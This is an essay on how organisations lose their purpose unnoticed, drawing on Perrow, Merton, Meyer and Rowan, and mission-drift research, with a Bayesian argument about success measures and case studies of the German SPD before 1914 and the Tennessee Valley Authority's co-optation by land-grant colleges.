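# Mission drift, capture and self-assessment: how an organisation's success can hide its failure

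## What it means for an organisation to lose its purpose without noticing

Most organisations begin with a written purpose, in a charity's deed, a party's programme or an agency's founding statute. Day to day, managers need something easier to count, so they judge how well they are doing by members, revenue, launches or targets met. Whatever they count for this is the organisation's success measure. Because this measure is different from the purpose, an organisation can grow, win praise and hit its targets while no longer doing what its founders set it up to do. Its own reports may not show this, since the people who write them usually work from the same counts.

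Sociologists have written about the problem for most of a century. Management scholars have more recently studied it as "mission drift", in which an organisation's activities gradually move away from its stated purpose. Critics say it has happened to organisations including a political party, a space agency, a hospital trust, a development bank, a microfinance lender and now the developers of artificial intelligence.

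### Four situations that look alike from outside

Suppose a charity sets out to teach adults to read and publishes the number of people who enrol each year.

In a *known failure*, the charity tests its pupils at the end of the course and finds that most still cannot read a page. The trustees discuss the result. Everyone still agrees on the purpose and has the information they need to act.

In a *hidden failure*, the teaching is just as poor, but nobody tests the pupils. Enrolment rises and the trustees congratulate the staff. They all want adults to learn to read, and they believe it is happening.

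*Unnoticed replacement* takes longer. A funder starts to pay the charity for each certificate it awards. Staff learn that applicants who already read fairly well earn certificates quickly, and recruit more of them. After ten years, the charity is competent at issuing certificates, although nobody voted for that and each step looked sensible at the time. A reading test at the end of the course would not reveal the change, because these pupils would pass it, so someone would have to test them on arrival as well.

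In an *open change*, the trustees conclude that the town now needs job training more than reading lessons. They vote, amend the deed and tell the donors, who can take their money elsewhere if they dislike the decision.

A charity that knows it is failing to teach reading needs better teaching or more money. If it is failing without knowing it, it needs a better measure of its results. If enrolment has replaced reading as its purpose without anyone noticing, the change is harder to reverse, because by then the charity has hired and promoted people who are good at enrolment. If it changed its purpose openly, the only questions left are whether the new purpose is a good one and whether the right people chose it. A failure that stays hidden long enough tends to turn into an unnoticed change of purpose, as the staff who cared about reading retire and the staff who are good at enrolment take over.

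### Stated goals, rules and ceremonies

In 1961 the American sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished an organisation's official goals from its operative goals. Official goals are the purposes it states in its charter, mission statement or reports. Operative goals are the purposes its budgets, promotions and daily decisions serve. For example, a hospital's charter may promise care for the whole city while its board spends the money on whatever attracts private patients. Perrow's main illustration was voluntary general hospitals. He argued that as an organisation grows, its most pressing task may be raising capital, gaining legitimacy, finding skilled people or coordinating them. That task shapes who holds power, and the power structure limits which goals the organisation pursues in practice.

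Perrow thought official goals were "purposely vague and general", a phrase Kerr (1975) quotes in an article on systems that reward the behaviour they are supposed to discourage. Kerr's example is the statement that all Americans are entitled to health care. Almost nobody objects to it until the operative version has to specify where the money will come from. Anyone who acts on a vague purpose has to choose among ways of pursuing it, and the charter rarely settles the choice, so a gap between official and operative goals is not wrong in itself. The question in a given case is whether the operative goals still serve the official ones.

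An organisation can lose its purpose through goal displacement, in which something that ought to serve the purpose, such as a rule, a measure or the organisation's own survival, replaces it. In *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), the sociologist Robert K. Merton briefly described groups whose activities began as instruments and became ends in themselves. He explained how this happens in bureaucracies in a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). A bureaucracy functions only if its officials behave reliably, so it trains them to follow rules. It instils more devotion than the work requires, much as an engineer builds a margin of strength into a bridge. The devotion then shifts from the purpose to the rules, and "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". Officials then apply the rules even to cases they were not written for. For example, US naturalisation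 officials held that Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot of Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole, could not become a citizen because the American expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence.

Nobody in Merton's account is lazy or corrupt. Promotion by seniority, pensions and graded salaries all reward conformity, and colleagues who expect to spend their careers together defend one another against criticism. He thought members of the group seldom fully grasp the inadequacy unless they have detached themselves from what the rules mean to them. Clients grasp it quickly, as Balchen presumably did, but they have little leverage over a public monopoly, whereas a private firm's dissatisfied customer can go to a competitor. Merton's evidence is a handful of anecdotes and other writers' observations, and he doesn't estimate how common displacement is, so his essay is best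 read as an explanation of how conscientious people could produce it.

Merton's officials take the rules too seriously, whereas Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, describe organisations that keep rules and structures largely for show. Laws, professions and public opinion lead people to expect certain things of a respectable organisation, such as a safety department or a planning unit. An organisation that has them gains legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not they improve the work. But the expected structure often fits the practical work badly, and a manager who enforced it strictly would only create a public record of the misfit. Organisations avoid this by decoupling, which means keeping the formal procedures in place while the actual work goes on separately. For example, a firm may commission econometric analyses that nobody reads, because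 investors expect a serious plan to contain them.

Decoupling limits what an organisation can know about itself. As Meyer and Rowan describe it, goals grow vague, categories replace results, and inspection becomes a ritual. Hospitals count patients treated but pay little attention to cure rates, and schools produce graduates but play down measures of what those graduates learned. Trustees, accrediting agencies and government departments go along with this because it is easier to accept a credential at face value than to check what it represents. Meyer and Rowan also observe that the American federal government of their day was keen to evaluate social programmes under state, local or private control but usually did not evaluate those it controlled completely.

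They did not regard any of this as fraud. They took no position on its overall effect, and accepted that an atmosphere of confidence might lead people to do better work than close inspection would. Defenders of a decoupled organisation can therefore reasonably argue that the ceremony secures the money and patience staff need to do the real work. This may be true in a particular case, but someone who sees only the ceremony cannot tell whether the real work has stopped.

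Both mechanisms arise mainly from the organisation's own habits. Outside groups can also displace its purpose, through co-optation or capture. In co-optation, the organisation secures outside groups' support by bringing them into its decisions, which gives them influence over policy. In capture, an organisation, often a regulator, comes to serve the interests of a group it ought to control or treat impartially.

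### Mission drift, and whether it is always bad

The phrase "mission drift" comes mostly from research on social enterprises, which pursue a social aim by commercial means, and in that research it is nearly always an accusation. In *Anchors Aweigh* (2019), Grimes, Williams and Zhao tried to develop a theory of mission drift that would apply to any organisation and leave open whether drift does harm.

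They define drift as a discontinuity that outside audiences perceive between what an organisation does and what they had taken it to be. It starts when conflicting and changing values, inside the organisation and around it, lead it to act in ways that break with its past. The form these departures take depends on how closely leaders attend to their surroundings and how freely they can allocate resources. When leaders pay close attention, the departures tend to be coordinated; otherwise, members improvise separately. The predicted effect of resources is U-shaped. Organisations with very little slack bend their core business towards whoever funds them, while those with a great deal indulge in large experiments, as AOL did when its inflated share price let it buy Time Warner for $165 billion. Those in the middle mostly stick to their core business and make changes at the edges.

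Audiences then judge separately whether the departure is authentic, meaning in keeping with what the organisation has claimed to be, and whether it is responsive, meaning suited to a changed environment. An organisation can do well on one and badly on the other. Blockbuster, the video rental chain, recommitted to its existing business while viewers moved online, and observers judged it unresponsive. Google went into robotics, health and biotechnology, far from its stated mission of organising the world's information, and audiences saw this as a deliberate extension. Grimes and colleagues therefore regard some drift as useful adaptation and argue that an organisation that never departed from its image might die.

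According to the theory, leaders first respond to outsiders' complaints with words. They may play down the departure from the mission, argue that it fits the mission, or describe the organisation more broadly, as Tesla did when it dropped "Motors" from its name. If words fail, they change how the organisation runs. Nike published a code of conduct after activists exposed conditions in its supply chain, and Disney moved its films for adults to a separate label, Touchstone.

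The corporate examples illustrate the theory but don't test it, and the benefits they show are mostly commercial: survival, growth and a better reputation. Grimes and colleagues acknowledge that drift is no panacea and that its effect on society remains unclear. They also acknowledge that drift might benefit an organisation while failing society, which is the main concern for an organisation with a public purpose.

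If drift exists only where an audience perceives it, as their definition holds, then an organisation that has abandoned its purpose to general applause has not drifted. The plainer sense of the term, a gradual movement away from the stated purpose whether or not anyone has noticed, fits such a case better. The perceptual definition also makes it too easy to repair drift by changing the perception. After years of criticism over privacy, Facebook replaced its mission of making the world "more open and connected" with one about building community. According to the same theory, organisations often alter their identity to fit what they are already doing. A new mission statement can thus turn an unnoticed replacement of purpose into an open change after the fact, while removing the old standard for judging the organisation. It therefore matters whether the organisation decided to change its purpose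 before its conduct changed or only afterwards.

In a published reply, *Anchors Aweigh?*, Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) argue that drift cannot be defined until mission is. They object that Grimes and his co-authors assume a single, clear purpose which all the important parties accept, but many organisations have several. The reply distinguishes singular missions, segregated missions (several purposes, each housed in its own unit) and integrated missions (several purposes that the organisation tries to combine). Drift is fairly easy to recognise when the mission is singular. When it is segregated, different audiences can see the same shift as faithful or as a betrayal. When it is integrated, it is unclear what to measure drift against. For example, a nanotechnology start-up that spends more on basic science may be neglecting its products or investing in better ones, and observers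 will judge this according to how they think science and products fit together.

*Anchors Aweigh* argues that conflicting values push an organisation off course. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues reply that an organisation with several purposes may need people who disagree, because each group guards the purpose it cares about and prevents the others from taking over. They also doubt the theory's prediction that audiences forgive a departure more readily when it is deliberate, since research on broken expectations suggests to them that people respond more harshly to a visible, intentional breach. Finally, they object that including deliberate moves confuses drift with strategy, because earlier writers used "drift" to mean something slow and unintended that people often recognise only in retrospect.

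The reply seems right on that last point. Google's move into biotechnology was a decision, and calling it drift blurs the distinction that matters most for accountability, between unnoticed replacement of a purpose and open change. The point about multiple purposes is also sound. It protects an organisation from critics who pick one of its purposes and ignore the rest, but it also gives the organisation a permanent excuse, because one of three purposes will usually be going well. A fair test has to fix the purposes and their order of priority from the founding documents before anyone looks at the results.

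The more recent *From mission drift to practice drift* (*Organization Studies*, 2025) returns to unintended drift, but shifts attention from missions to practices, the routine ways in which people do their work. It describes practice drift as a process that grows out of tensions and that members of the organisation neither intend, notice nor want. The article distinguishes between partial mission drift, economically driven practice drift and mission-driven practice drift. The last label suggests that commitment to the cause can itself carry daily work off course. The article also allows for drift that leaves the mission unharmed, and it separates elements that drive drift from elements that blur it. A rising success measure seems likely to be one of the blurring elements, though that is an inference from the term.

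The 2025 article describes drift that insiders miss. This is compatible with the 2019 theory by Grimes and his co-authors, which describes drift that outsiders see, because both can be true of one organisation at the same time. However, outsiders who rely on the organisation's own figures may be no better placed than the staff to notice drift.

### A success measure as evidence

How much, then, should a good figure reassure anyone? A success measure is evidence that an organisation serves its purpose only if the measure would look different had the purpose been lost. Probability theory makes this exact. Take two possibilities, that the organisation serves its purpose and that it does not, and let an observer begin at even odds, 50% for each. Bayes' rule gives the belief after a piece of evidence:

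belief after = (0.5 × probability of the evidence if the purpose is served) ÷ (0.5 × that probability + 0.5 × probability of the evidence if it is not)

As a hypothetical example, suppose high revenue has probability 0.9 when an organisation serves its purpose and 0.8 when it does not, because customers or donors pay in either case. An observer who starts out 50% confident that the organisation serves its purpose would, after seeing high revenue, be 0.45 ÷ 0.85, or about 53%, confident. Now suppose an outcome study measures whether the people the organisation exists to help are better off, and comes out favourable with probability 0.8 if they are and 0.2 if they are not. One favourable study would raise the observer's confidence from 50% to 80%.

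| Evidence (illustrative) | Probability if purpose served | Probability if not served | Belief after, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High revenue | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| Low revenue | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% |
| Favourable outcome study | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Best of three outcome studies is favourable | 0.992 | 0.488 | 67% |

How much a piece of evidence should change our view depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, not on how high the first one is. The ratio is 1.125 (0.9 ÷ 0.8) for high revenue and 4 for the outcome study. An annual report that would praise the year's work with probability 0.99 whatever had happened has a ratio of 1, so it should not change anyone's view.

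Several years of high revenue are weaker evidence that an organisation is still serving its purpose than they seem, because the years are not independent. Whatever keeps revenue high in one year even when the organisation has lost its purpose, such as a strong brand or a lack of competitors, is probably still there the next, so a twelfth good year adds very little to the evidence from the first eleven. Even if the years were independent, it would take twelve good ones in a row to match one favourable outcome study.

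The last row of the table shows the effect of publishing evidence selectively. Suppose the organisation commissions three independent studies and publishes only the most favourable. The chance of at least one favourable result is 0.992 if the organisation serves its purpose and 0.488 if it does not. A reader who knows about the selection should be only 67% confident that the organisation serves its purpose, but one who does not know will be 80% confident, even though no study contains a false figure. This is one reason to prefer independent evaluation, a judgement by people whose pay, access and careers do not depend on the organisation.

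Revenue can still be useful evidence that an organisation is serving its purpose. Meyer and Rowan observe that where customers can easily judge a product, markets tend to form, buyers inspect what they get and efficient organisations survive. A bakery that stopped making edible bread would soon lose its customers, so the probability of high revenue without the purpose might be 0.1 instead of 0.8. Revenue is weaker evidence when the output is hard to judge, or when the people who pay are not the people the organisation is there to serve. Any measure also becomes weaker evidence once pay and promotion depend on it, because staff then have reason to keep it high whether or not the organisation serves its purpose. Kerr's perverse rewards and the reading charity's certificates are both examples of this.

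The probabilities in a real case are matters of judgement, and a critic can choose them as unfairly as a public relations office can. But to do the calculation, both have to say what the figure would have been if the organisation had lost its purpose.

### The questions for each case

That question needs facts, and the same four enquiries can be made of a political party in 1914 and an AI developer in 2026.

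- **What was the purpose?** The founding documents come before the current mission statement, because somebody may have rewritten the statement to fit later conduct. Where there were several purposes, the order in which the founders ranked them matters too.
- **What did the organisation count as success?** Its budget, its promotions and the figures its leaders quoted when they claimed a good year usually answer this better than its reports do.
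- **Who noticed the gap, and how?** It might have been a member of staff, a client, a journalist or an official inquiry, with or without access to anything beyond the published figures. If the organisation's own self-evaluation found the gap, that counts against the doubts of the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky about whether organisations can evaluate themselves.
- **What do the defenders say?** They may hold that the measure did track the purpose, that the purpose changed openly and for good reason, that the critics have picked out one purpose among several, or that without the compromise the organisation would not have survived to do any good at all. Sometimes they are right.

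## The German Social Democratic Party before 1914

The Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD) set out to replace capitalism with socialism. It belonged to the Second International, a federation of socialist parties that had resolved at Basel in 1912 to do everything possible to prevent a war. By then the SPD was the largest party in the Reichstag, the German parliament, and on the eve of the First World War it had about a million members. On 4 August 1914 its deputies voted unanimously for the loans to pay for the war (Walter Mühlhausen, *Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD)*, 1914-1918-online, 2015).

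### Growth that brought no power

The party was illegal from 1878 to 1890, though its candidates could still stand for the Reichstag. In February 1890, months before the ban lapsed, it won 1.4 million votes, more than any other party. It won the most votes in every later general election before the war, with 4.25 million in 1912.

| Election | Share of the vote | Seats (of 397) |
|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 19.8% | 35 |
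| 1893 | 23.3% | 44 |
| 1898 | 27.2% | 56 |
| 1903 | 31.7% | 81 |
| 1907 | 28.9% | 43 |
| 1912 | 34.8% | 110 |

The party won a smaller share of seats than of votes because its supporters lived mainly in cities, where constituencies had far more voters than in the countryside. But even 110 seats did not bring it close to governing. *The German Social Democratic Party 1890-1914 as a Political Model* (Nettl, 1965) explains that the Imperial government did not depend on election results. The chancellor had to bargain for a majority to pass laws, but the parties that supplied it did not expect a share in power.

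The SPD kept itself more isolated than other parties did. It believed that the existing order would collapse and expected to take over afterwards, so Nettl calls it an "inheritor party". In the meantime it put great energy into growing. It ran newspapers, publishing houses, singing groups and a school for officials, and by 1912 it had 125 local children's commissions and 574 youth commissions. The executive's report to each party congress opened with accounts that resembled the state budget. Increasingly, the report dwelt on welfare work and on signs of growth such as newspaper circulation, by which the party measured its success. These subjects took precedence over the speeches on the political problems of the day.

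The party's rising membership was weak evidence that socialism was any closer, because a vast mutual-aid society for workers, with no prospect of changing the political order, would have produced much the same figures. Members could still reasonably read the figures as progress towards socialism. If capitalism was going to collapse without help, the party's job was to be large and disciplined when it did, and every new member made it more so. Older members also remembered the years of illegality, when survival itself was an achievement.

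Better evidence would have been a change in who held power. The party wanted ministers who answered to parliament, and it wanted to abolish Prussia's three-class franchise, which gave more weight to the votes of the rich. By 1914 it had achieved neither. Failing that, the next best evidence would have been signs that the party was preparing to use its strength even if doing so harmed the party, such as a plan, agreed with the trade unions, for what to do if war came. Nettl's account suggests the party avoided such subjects. Between 1882 and 1914 its theoretical journal, *Neue Zeit*, printed one article on society after the revolution, which covered the history of such visions. Members hardly discussed how a revolution might happen, and they denounced war as an abstract evil. In a secret agreement of February 1906, the party's leaders also promised to play down policies that offended the unions.

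Some socialists noticed the problem at the time. At the International's Amsterdam congress in 1904, French socialists complained of the "political powerlessness" of German Social Democracy and argued that strength could be measured only by political power, but the Germans outvoted them. Within the party, Eduard Bernstein and other "revisionists" had argued since 1898 that socialists should work through existing institutions. The party congress of 1903 rejected what would have been an open change of purpose, or at least of the route to it. On the left, Rosa Luxemburg attacked the party's satisfaction with its own organisation. Members could debate policy freely for most of the period, but the few who questioned how the party was run were told they lacked the experience to judge.

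### Michels's argument

Robert Michels gave the fullest diagnosis in *Political Parties* (1911), using the SPD as his main example of what he called the iron law of oligarchy. He had been an active party member from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), and knew the party's literature well.

He argues first that a large organisation has to delegate, because ten thousand people cannot meet often enough, or hear one another well enough, to run it themselves. Some early English trade unions chose their delegates by lot or in rotation. This became impractical as the work grew to include law, negotiation and accounts, so organisations began to employ full-time officials.

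Officials then learn things that members don't know. They master tax questions and the rules of procedure, while members receive summary reports and committees settle important matters behind closed doors. Michels thought the main cause of oligarchy was that members could not do without this expertise. A leader who threatens to resign appears to submit to the members' judgement but usually gets his way, because nobody is ready to replace him. Michels added that this happens even when the offer is sincere.

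Leaders also control how members hear from critics. The SPD forbade its members to write for the capitalist press, and its leaders discouraged socialist periodicals founded with private money, so dissenters had to publish in papers the leadership controlled. In some districts leaders took turns nominating one another as congress delegates, and the members who voted for them often did not notice.

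Party work also became a livelihood. In the early days local agents kept their ordinary jobs and received little or nothing for political work, but their successors drew salaries. Michels reports that of 141 students at the party school in 1910–11, 52 were already experienced employees of the labour movement and 49 found jobs in it as soon as the course ended. The other 40 went back to manual labour, which such students tended to resent. Jacobin, although critical of Michels's theory, accepts that party posts brought workers social mobility and relative affluence, and that those who took them typically ceased to be working class.

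People in this position have reason to avoid anything that might lead the state to close the organisation down. A general strike or a campaign against the army would endanger its newspapers, funds and salaries, and decades of work. Caution becomes a habit, and preserving the organisation, originally a means to socialism, becomes the aim, a change known as goal displacement. Michels summed up the argument as "Who says organization, says oligarchy", and expected even the most revolutionary party to become conservative in the normal course of its development.

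He documents the rise of the officials well. The last step, from rule by officials to a change of purpose, is less secure because it depends on where the officials' interests lie. Nettl argues that the power of the SPD's bureaucracy rested largely on the party's isolation from the rest of society. If so, its officials had a reason to oppose any truce with the government as well as a reason to avoid provoking it. Lenin's Bolsheviks, a small party under tight central control, were at least as oligarchical as the SPD, yet they opposed the war and seized power in 1917. Rule by a few does not seem enough to make a party cautious, and perhaps the party must also have a great deal to lose.

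### The vote of 4 August 1914

The deputies met on 3 August to decide how to vote on the war loans, and supported them by 78 votes to 14. Party discipline required the minority to follow the majority, so the next day all of them voted for the loans in the Reichstag. Hugo Haase, one of the two party chairmen, had opposed the loans in private but read out the statement supporting them. The public vote hid the dissent of about 15% of those who had voted at the meeting.

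The party's capitulation stunned sympathisers abroad. The Russian revolutionary Leon Trotsky said it shocked him more than the declaration of war, a remark quoted by Faulkner in *A Marxist History of the World part 67 Reform or Revolution*. Readers of Michels had less reason to be surprised, since his book had predicted a general conservatism three years earlier. He could not have fitted the theory to the event, which counts in its favour, but many different decisions would have confirmed such a general prediction. The English edition of 1915 added a chapter on party life in wartime, but it was written after the vote and so is not a prediction.

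The party defended itself by saying that it had changed neither its principles nor its purpose. In the speech reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *The Socialists Support the War (August 4, 1914)*, Haase blamed the war on imperialist policies that the SPD rejected and said it had worked for peace to the last minute. He argued that the choice was no longer for or against war, because Germany faced invasion. He added that a victory for "Russian despotism" would endanger Germany's future freedom, and that the International had always recognised a nation's right to defend itself. Mühlhausen likewise attributes the vote to the party's belief that the war against Tsarist Russia was defensive, and to its hope for the political recognition that the state had long denied it.

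The SPD's defenders can also point out that the other parties held 287 of the 397 seats, so the SPD could not have blocked the loans by itself. A refusal would have been symbolic, and it might have brought back the ban. But a party that had promised to resist war could still have refused, or at least abstained.

According to a rival interpretation of the 1914 vote, ordinary Social Democrats were patriotic and afraid of Russia, and the deputies voted as their supporters wished. If that is right, the leaders were representing their voters, and the vote is not evidence that an oligarchy had replaced the members' aims with its own.

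There were no opinion polls, and workers left few letters or diaries, so historians have to judge workers' mood from crowds. Wegner's article on German workers' anti-war protests, *Die Antikriegsproteste der deutschen Arbeiter am Vorabend des Ersten Weltkrieges*, estimates that at least 750,000 people attended meetings across the country on 28 and 29 July. The Leipzig party newspaper estimated that 50,000 people protested in that city and 60 attended a rally for war. Wegner concludes that it is untenable to claim that enthusiastic workers pushed their party into supporting the war.

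The figures should be treated with some caution because many of the local counts come from the party's own newspapers, although the Berlin police also counted 27,400 people in halls in and around the capital on 28 July. More importantly, people protested before they knew that Russia had ordered a general mobilisation. Wegner himself says this news broke the resistance of the parliamentary group and turned the party's leading theorist, Karl Kautsky, from a fervent opponent of war into a supporter. It may also have changed the minds of many voters, so a man who marched for peace on 28 July could have wanted his deputy to vote for national defence a week later.

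The leaders' actions during the protests are more telling. On 28 July about 2,000 people gathered outside the offices of *Vorwärts*, the party's main newspaper, and representatives of the executive told them to go home. That same day, by Wegner's account, Albert Südekum of the SPD promised the chancellor that the party would take no action. The leaders had therefore begun to rule out resistance before they could know how their voters would react to Russian mobilisation. This fits Michels's picture of cautious officials deciding for everyone else. It does not establish that they were protecting the organisation, since leaders who thought resistance hopeless or dreaded a Russian victory might have done the same.

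Later events also count against a purely organisational explanation. The number of deputies who opposed the loans in internal votes rose from 14 to 44 by December 1915, although the party had no less to lose than before. Doubts about whether the war was defensive would explain this rise better. The opponents who founded a separate party in 1917 included Kautsky and Bernstein, who had been on opposite sides of the revisionist dispute, while some pre-war radicals stayed with the majority.

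The vote therefore supports Michels only moderately. The party's habits before the war support him better, especially its reports full of growth and its silence about how it would use its strength. Defenders of the majority can also point to October 1918, when it joined a parliamentary government that made ministers responsible to the Reichstag and abolished the three-class franchise. Mühlhausen judges that these reforms came too late to prevent revolution.

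### How iron is the law?

Michels called his finding a fundamental sociological law, but he acknowledged that education could make members better at controlling their leaders. Later researchers looked for organisations that did not fit it.

The best-known exception is the International Typographical Union, the American printers' union that Lipset, Trow and Coleman studied in *Union Democracy* (1956). Two organised parties competed for its leadership for decades, and sitting officers regularly lost. *Union Democracy* attributes this to several conditions, most of which block a step in Michels's argument. Printers were well paid and respected, so a defeated officer could return to the trade without losing much income or status. They worked odd hours and spent their free time together in clubs that the leadership did not run, where members learned political skills and heard criticism. Many local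 branches were older than the national union and had stayed independent, which gave an opposition somewhere to organise. Lipset and his colleagues thought few large organisations would meet these conditions, so their study mainly shows that Michels's law has limits.

A union that has already become oligarchical may also recover. In *Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy* (2000), Voss and Sherman compared American local unions that had substantially changed their goals and tactics with others that had changed little. They identified three influences on the unions that changed: a political crisis that brought in new leaders, people who had been activists outside the labour movement, and pressure for innovation from the national union. The third fits poorly with Michels's theory, which expects central officials to make unions more conservative.

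Measuring how common the pattern is requires a larger sample than case studies provide. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, examined 683 of the largest wikis on Wikia, a commercial host for websites that volunteers write together, using every edit from 2004 to April 2010. Anyone could open an account, and many of the wikis had little formal bureaucracy, so one might hope to find the iron law of oligarchy failing there.

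On average, it held. When the number of registered contributors grew about 2.7-fold (a one-unit rise in its logarithm, if the logarithm is natural), the odds of appointing a new administrator were 19% lower. A 1% rise in registered contributors went with a 3% rise in administrative edits by administrators, controlling for the total amount of such work. It also went with a 5% rise in the number of experienced members' contributions that administrators deleted, controlling for how much those members wrote.

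These results are averages, and Shaw and Hill note that some wikis looked much more democratic than others, which suggests a tendency rather than a law. They are also better evidence of who held power than of what they used it for. Shaw and Hill treat the deletions as a sign that administrators' interests had diverged from those of other members, but an administrator who deletes a colleague's work may be defending a privilege or correcting a mistake. To tell which, someone would have to read the deleted edits and judge whether the wiki was better without them.

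## The Tennessee Valley Authority and its local partners

Michels traced the SPD's caution to what happened inside the party. Philip Selznick, an American sociologist who had studied under Merton, examined how outside allies changed the policy of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). The TVA was a public corporation that became one of the most admired creations of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme of reform during the Depression.

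### What Congress created

The valley covers about 42,000 square miles in seven southern states. In the early 1930s it had little industry, frequent floods, badly eroded hills and widespread malaria. The federal government already owned a wartime munitions plant at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, and on 18 May 1933 Roosevelt signed an Act that gave the plant to a new corporation with much wider duties. The Act's full title, reproduced in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Tennessee Valley Authority Act of 1933* (2016), lists navigation, flood control, reforestation, "the proper use of marginal lands", agricultural and industrial development, and national defence. The corporation had its own three-member board, which could build dams, make fertiliser, sell electricity and buy land, by compulsion if necessary.

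The title of the Act that created the TVA does not mention electricity. Facing South (1995) concludes that power was peripheral for the legislators and that the agency quickly made it the main business. It is right about the agency, whose power programme had operating expenses of about $187 million a year by 1959, against $29 million for everything else. But it probably reads too much into the Act's wording when it describes the legislators' priorities. Congress's authority over rivers came from its constitutional power to regulate commerce, which covers navigation, so the drafters had a legal reason to put navigation first whatever they cared about most. The Act is therefore only a partial guide to how the founders ranked the agency's purposes.

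By most of the measures outsiders used, the Authority did very well. In the mid-1930s, one farm in 25 in Tennessee and Alabama had electricity. By 1944 about 85,000 farms across the seven states had it, according to figures from the Authority's chairman, David Lilienthal, repeated in TVA's *The Cooperative Model*. Science News' *From the August 8, 1936, issue* described TVA as one of the most significant movements in American history, even leaving aside the public fight over electric power. Time's *TVA's Triumph* praised the directors for hiring on merit when Tennessee's Senator Kenneth McKellar wanted the jobs for patronage. American Heritage's *The TVA* counts 65 heads of state who eventually visited, many of whom went home to imitate it.

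Visitors admired the method as well as the dams. Lilienthal called it "grass roots" democracy, meaning that a federal agency should make its decisions in the region it serves and work through existing local institutions instead of sending in its own officials. By about 1950 the Authority was cooperating with more than 700 state and local bodies, public and private. The method answered a common fear about the New Deal, that planners in Washington would run people's lives.

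### What Selznick found

Selznick went to the valley in 1942 and 1943. The Authority let him read its files and interview its staff, and he talked to people in the agencies it worked with. His book, *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), concentrates on the farm programme, where the Authority had applied its method most fully.

The three directors had divided the work between them in July 1933 (Financial History, 2022). The chairman, Arthur Morgan, was an engineer and social reformer who believed in community planning. Lilienthal, a lawyer, took electric power. Harcourt Morgan (no relation), the president of the University of Tennessee, took agriculture. He "spoke for farm owners" (Tennessee Encyclopedia, *Tennessee Valley Authority*). The Social Welfare History Project's *The Tennessee Valley Authority* describes him as an advocate for commercial farmers who distrusted experiments in government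 planning.

Harcourt Morgan's university was one of the land-grant colleges, which Congress had endowed with public land in the nineteenth century to teach agriculture and engineering. Each college ran an extension service that placed an adviser, the county agent, in most rural counties. In 1934 the Authority, the US Department of Agriculture and the colleges of the seven valley states signed an agreement that left dealings with farmers largely to these services. The Authority made phosphate fertiliser at Muscle Shoals and helped pay for extra extension staff. The county agents organised "test-demonstration" farms, where a farmer received the fertiliser, followed an agreed plan and let his neighbours see the results.

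The agents had their own political ties. Early in the century, farmers in many counties had formed a "farm bureau" to support the local agent, and in 1919 these bureaus united in the American Farm Bureau Federation. By the 1930s the Federation was the most powerful farm lobby in the country. Its members tended to be landowners who farmed for the market. Selznick concluded that when the Authority delegated its farm programme to the colleges, it also took on this group's outlook and quarrels.

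He found that this affected who received help. The programme encouraged farmers to replace row crops on the hills with grass or trees, which suited landowners who could set some land aside and wait for the return. Tenants who owed their landlords a share of that year's cotton could do neither. Black farmers, many of them tenants, were further disadvantaged because the Authority dealt with the white land-grant colleges and gave the separate Black colleges almost no role. Grant reaches a similar judgement about the Authority as a whole in *TVA and Black Americans*, arguing that its plans for a revived valley included Black residents mainly in their traditional subordinate positions.

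The Authority, itself a New Deal agency, also sided with opponents of the New Deal against other New Deal agencies. The Soil Conservation Service, founded in 1935, competed with the county agents by sending its own experts to work with farmers on erosion. The Farm Security Administration lent money to tenants and other poor farmers, and the Farm Bureau wanted Congress to abolish it. Selznick reported that the Authority's agricultural staff tried to keep the Soil Conservation Service out of the valley and would not work with the Farm Security Administration.

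The last change was in how much land the Authority bought. At Norris, its first big reservoir, it bought a strip of varying width along the whole shoreline. Its foresters and planners wanted public ownership to protect the soil and give people access to the water. The agricultural staff wanted farmers to keep as much land as possible, and they prevailed. At later reservoirs the Authority bought much less land beyond what it needed for the water. In Selznick's view, an agency that Congress had set up partly for conservation had reversed a conservation policy.

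### How co-optation works

Selznick explained all of this by co-optation, which he defined as bringing outsiders into an organisation as a means of "averting threats to its stability or existence" (quoted in Betz, 1964, *Philip Selznick*).

The Authority was a new federal body in a region suspicious of Washington, and private power companies wanted to destroy it. A hostile farm lobby would have made it much easier for those companies to find votes in Congress. The Authority therefore offered to let the colleges run the farm programme, with its money and its fertiliser, in exchange for support in every county.

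The bargain gave the colleges influence beyond the programme. Harcourt Morgan sat on the board, and people with an extension background filled the department that dealt with farming. They could argue from inside the Authority for their views on land purchase and other federal agencies. The Authority had meant to give up control of fertiliser demonstrations, but its policy also changed in areas the bargain had not covered, including reservoir shores. Nobody had to bribe or deceive anyone, and the Authority, unlike a regulator captured by the industry it oversees, had invited its partners in.

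Selznick distinguished two forms of co-optation, according to what the organisation gives away.

In *formal* co-optation, the organisation shares the appearance of power. When it wants people to accept its authority, or needs help with routine work, it sets up committees and associations and invites the public to join. In the valley, for example, farmers formed local soil associations. By mid-1949 these and the larger cooperatives built on them served all but 10 of the valley's 125 counties, mainly by buying and handling fertiliser. Selznick thought the county agents effectively ran such groups. An account from Loyola University Chicago quotes his verdict that the groups shared "the burdens of and responsibility for power, rather than power itself". According to the same account, the families forced to move for Norris Dam learned who held the real power when the Authority took their land.

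In *informal* co-optation, the organisation shares actual power with a group that could seriously harm it. It usually does so quietly, because an open admission would damage its claim to act for everyone. The colleges and the Farm Bureau were such groups. They could influence what the Authority bought and whom it worked with, so they did not need seats on a farmers' committee.

An observer who counts meetings can easily misjudge the two forms of co-optation. A farmer on a soil association took part visibly but changed little, while the Farm Bureau changed a good deal without an official place in the Authority. A better test of a partner's influence is whether the organisation has ever done something it did not want to do because that partner insisted. On Selznick's evidence, the colleges pass this test and the soil associations fail it. Later sociologists have built on this contrast. *Power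 Relations across Organizations and Fields*, a 2021 chapter on Selznick's concepts, treats co-optation as an invitation to share power that can leave entrenched power in place.

### Why the change looked like success

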